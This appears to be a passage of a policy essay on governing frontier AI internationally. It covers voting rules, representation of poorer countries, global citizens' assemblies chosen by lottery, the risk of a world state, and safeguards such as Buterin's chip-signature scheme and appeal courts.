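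Negotiators who argue only about voting weights could miss an equally important choice, which is what happens when a vote fails. Suppose the treaty bans large runs unless members license them, and A and B ask for a licence. They have 85% of the computing power but are only two of the five members, so the licence fails under the same rule that defeated the pause. Requiring two majorities protects whatever the treaty allows or forbids by default.

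Even the vote by population counts governments' decisions rather than people's. Suppose 55% of people in C, D and E support the pause, and 30% of people in A and B do. Total support is then:

0.55 × 79% + 0.30 × 21% ≈ 49.8%.

The pause passes by 79 to 21 although slightly more than half of all people oppose it.

### Seats for poorer countries

If E stands for the rest of the world, more than 160 countries, including almost all the poorest, share a single vote. If every country had its own vote, those countries would have more than four fifths of the total. The negotiators who define the members would settle much of the outcome before anyone voted.

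The fund that helps poorer countries carry out the Montreal Protocol has an executive committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, so neither group can outvote the other. A similar committee for AI would give poorer countries real power over money and technical help without letting them dictate to the countries that have the computers.

A vote is also less useful to a government with no staff who can understand a safety evaluation. The body would have to pay for independent advisers, or poorer members would depend on briefings from the US government, the Chinese government or the companies. It would also have to consider issues other than catastrophe. Landemore, in an essay discussed below, contrasts a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution with a focus on development and control of data that is more common in Africa and India. A Kenyan health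 minister may care as much about affordable access to AI as about a pause, and a body with no power over access would have little to offer her.

### An assembly chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly would represent people without going through their governments. Organisers choose its members by lottery so that they resemble the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

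Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose such an assembly for the whole world in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of national governments and AI companies.

They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, also called the assurance game. They therefore think a slowdown needs verification and a witness that every side believes, but not a "global regulatory leviathan".

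Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the thresholds they apply, so a favourable report wouldn't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly is one answer to this problem. If its membership matched the world's population, about one member in six would be Chinese and one in 25 American, so neither country could easily dismiss it as the other's tool.

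The lay members couldn't inspect training records themselves, but they could judge whether the evaluators were independent, whether the thresholds were reasonable and whether a company had explained itself. It is less certain that both governments would trust them. Washington would suspect that Chinese members couldn't speak freely, and Beijing might not let anyone recruit members in China without its approval. And if countries are in a prisoner's dilemma instead, no observer could solve the problem unless there were also penalties.

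Landemore says more about powers in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a separate three-stage plan from August 2026. AI models would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, and a draft "constitution" could be ready within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly, convened by the UN, that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

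No court could enforce the assembly's result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades. She also suggests that countries which refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies. Losing these would worry Europe much more than the United States, which has most of the computing power. The assembly would also depend on governments to impose the penalty.

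### What earlier assemblies achieved

In 2021 a group of researchers and campaigners ran a Global Assembly on the climate crisis. They chose 100 places by lottery, weighted by population, and local organisations recruited candidates near each one. A second lottery chose one person per place. The members met online for 68 hours, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that a global lottery is feasible, but it had no formal role in the negotiations.

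A hundred people are also too few to settle a close question reliably. If 55% of humanity would support a pause after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 100 would contain fewer than 50 supporters about 13% of the time. With 1,000 members, the chance of getting the majority wrong falls below one in a thousand, but a country with Liberia's population would still have about an even chance of having no member.

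Meta has held larger forums. In 2022 it asked nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries to discuss bullying in its virtual reality products. Two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants. Large numbers of people can evidently deliberate across borders, but Meta chose the subject and kept the final decision.

The most impressive result was at the national level, in Taiwan. In March 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI to impersonate famous people. Thousands of recipients volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 of them to be representative of the population. They met in 44 online rooms, and 85% agreed on measures that included making platforms liable for losses. Parliament passed one law in May and another in July, and these advertisements had fallen by 94% by 2025, according to Audrey Tang's website.

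That success would be hard to repeat worldwide. Few voters defend fraud, and Taiwan had an elected parliament ready to act. The sample also matched the population only on the traits the organisers measured. Tang explains in an interview on archive.tw (2025) that they drew it from volunteers, who may care more about a subject than other people do.

Organisers are already trying to put citizens into global AI talks. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent global assembly that will start with climate and could later take up AI. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is calling for citizen deliberation inside the UN's Global Dialogue, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next meeting.

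### Who authorised them?

Critics object that being typical of a group doesn't give someone authority to decide for it. A retired teacher from Lagos may resemble millions of Nigerians, but they didn't choose her, she has promised them nothing, and they can't remove her if she decides badly. An elected politician may resemble her voters much less but has to answer to them. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who used the term "descriptive representation" for standing for people by resembling them.

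The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, objects more broadly to the book's proposal to replace elected politicians with citizens chosen by lottery. The reviewer thinks this would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". That is a strong objection to abolishing a parliament, since voters would lose a power they already have. It is weaker against adding an assembly to a global body such as the UN or the IAEA, because voters don't elect anyone to those bodies.

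Regular lotteries wouldn't give most people a turn either. If organisers chose a new assembly of 10,000 people every year, a person's chance of serving during 60 years of adult life would be only about one in 10,000. Tang has conceded, in a discussion published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that an assembly of that size would leave most of the world uninvited, and wants other ways for people to take part alongside it.

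Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) describes a more modest model from Belgium, a Brussels assembly on waste in which 45 citizens worked with 15 members of the regional parliament. Elected politicians usually still decide whether to adopt proposals from such assemblies, and most organisers the reporter interviewed see this as an advantage. An AI body could similarly require its council of governments to answer an assembly's recommendations in public and vote on them within a fixed time. This would give the citizens influence without claiming that selection by lottery entitles them to make binding decisions.

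### Is deliberation too slow?

Taiwan took four months to get from deliberation to its second law, with one parliament and a narrow subject. A global assembly needs translation, briefings from rival experts and time for people to change their minds. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within a year, the assembly might finish its report too late.

Landemore's first stage is fast because AI companies would run it through products that people already use. But she acknowledges that these users may not represent humanity, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that many of 25 leading models had more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. The companies would also summarise the public's answers, even though the constitution is supposed to govern those same companies. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled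 Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

Assemblies are better used for decisions that aren't urgent. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that they are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident or choosing an emergency response, but better at deciding which values should guide the rules and at reviewing officials' conduct. An assembly could decide in advance what kinds of danger justify a halt, let a small emergency panel order one, and review that decision before anyone extended the halt.

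### The fear of a world state

A more democratic body might also be more dangerous, because governments would be more willing to give it power. In 2025 Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, warned that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a totalitarian one-world state. He made this argument in a June interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat and in lectures in San Francisco that autumn. He said the state's ruler, whom he called the Antichrist, would win power by promising peace and safety. Thiel suggested that a state determined to prevent dangerous AI would have to control every computer and record what people typed.

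The worry also has secular grounds. Immanuel Kant feared in 1795 that a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", and preferred a federation of free states. An oppressive world government would leave people no other country to flee to, and no other country could resist it. If its police and soldiers were AI systems, it might not need anyone's cooperation to survive.

An agency with inspectors is a long way from that. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and no soldiers, and it can't tax anyone. But this comparison doesn't fully answer Thiel's point about computers, because enforcing a limit on AI may require more intrusive inspections over time. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two thirds every year. After five years it would need about 400 chips, and after eight years about 15. Inspectors who began with a few enormous data centres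 would eventually have to inspect university departments and small businesses.

Officials with the power to stop training could also use it to favour one company by halting its rival, which might give the favoured company a permanent lead. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a safeguard in January 2025. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, and would stop if any of the three refused. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't stop one laboratory's chips without stopping everyone else's. But an accidental failure to sign would also stop every chip. If each body independently had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%.

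People also need somewhere to appeal when an international body harms them. In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets without giving him a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on his assets because he had had no chance to defend himself. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year to review such cases, and removed Kadi from the list in 2012, 11 years after adding him. An AI body should have independent judges with access to its secret evidence from the start, so that companies don't have to wait as long as he did.

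The body's staff could also be one-sided. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile commentary on the AI employees' call for a slowdown, predicts that the call's signatories would run any international committee because experts who disagreed wouldn't want to join. Governments could reduce that danger by reserving places for sceptics of a slowdown and by giving inspection, decisions and appeals to separate organisations.

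None of these safeguards stops inspections from spreading to smaller computing clusters as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI falls. A treaty could set a minimum cluster size below which inspectors have no authority, and let only national parliaments lower it. Some dangerous projects would then escape detection, but inspectors would have no right to search a student's laptop.
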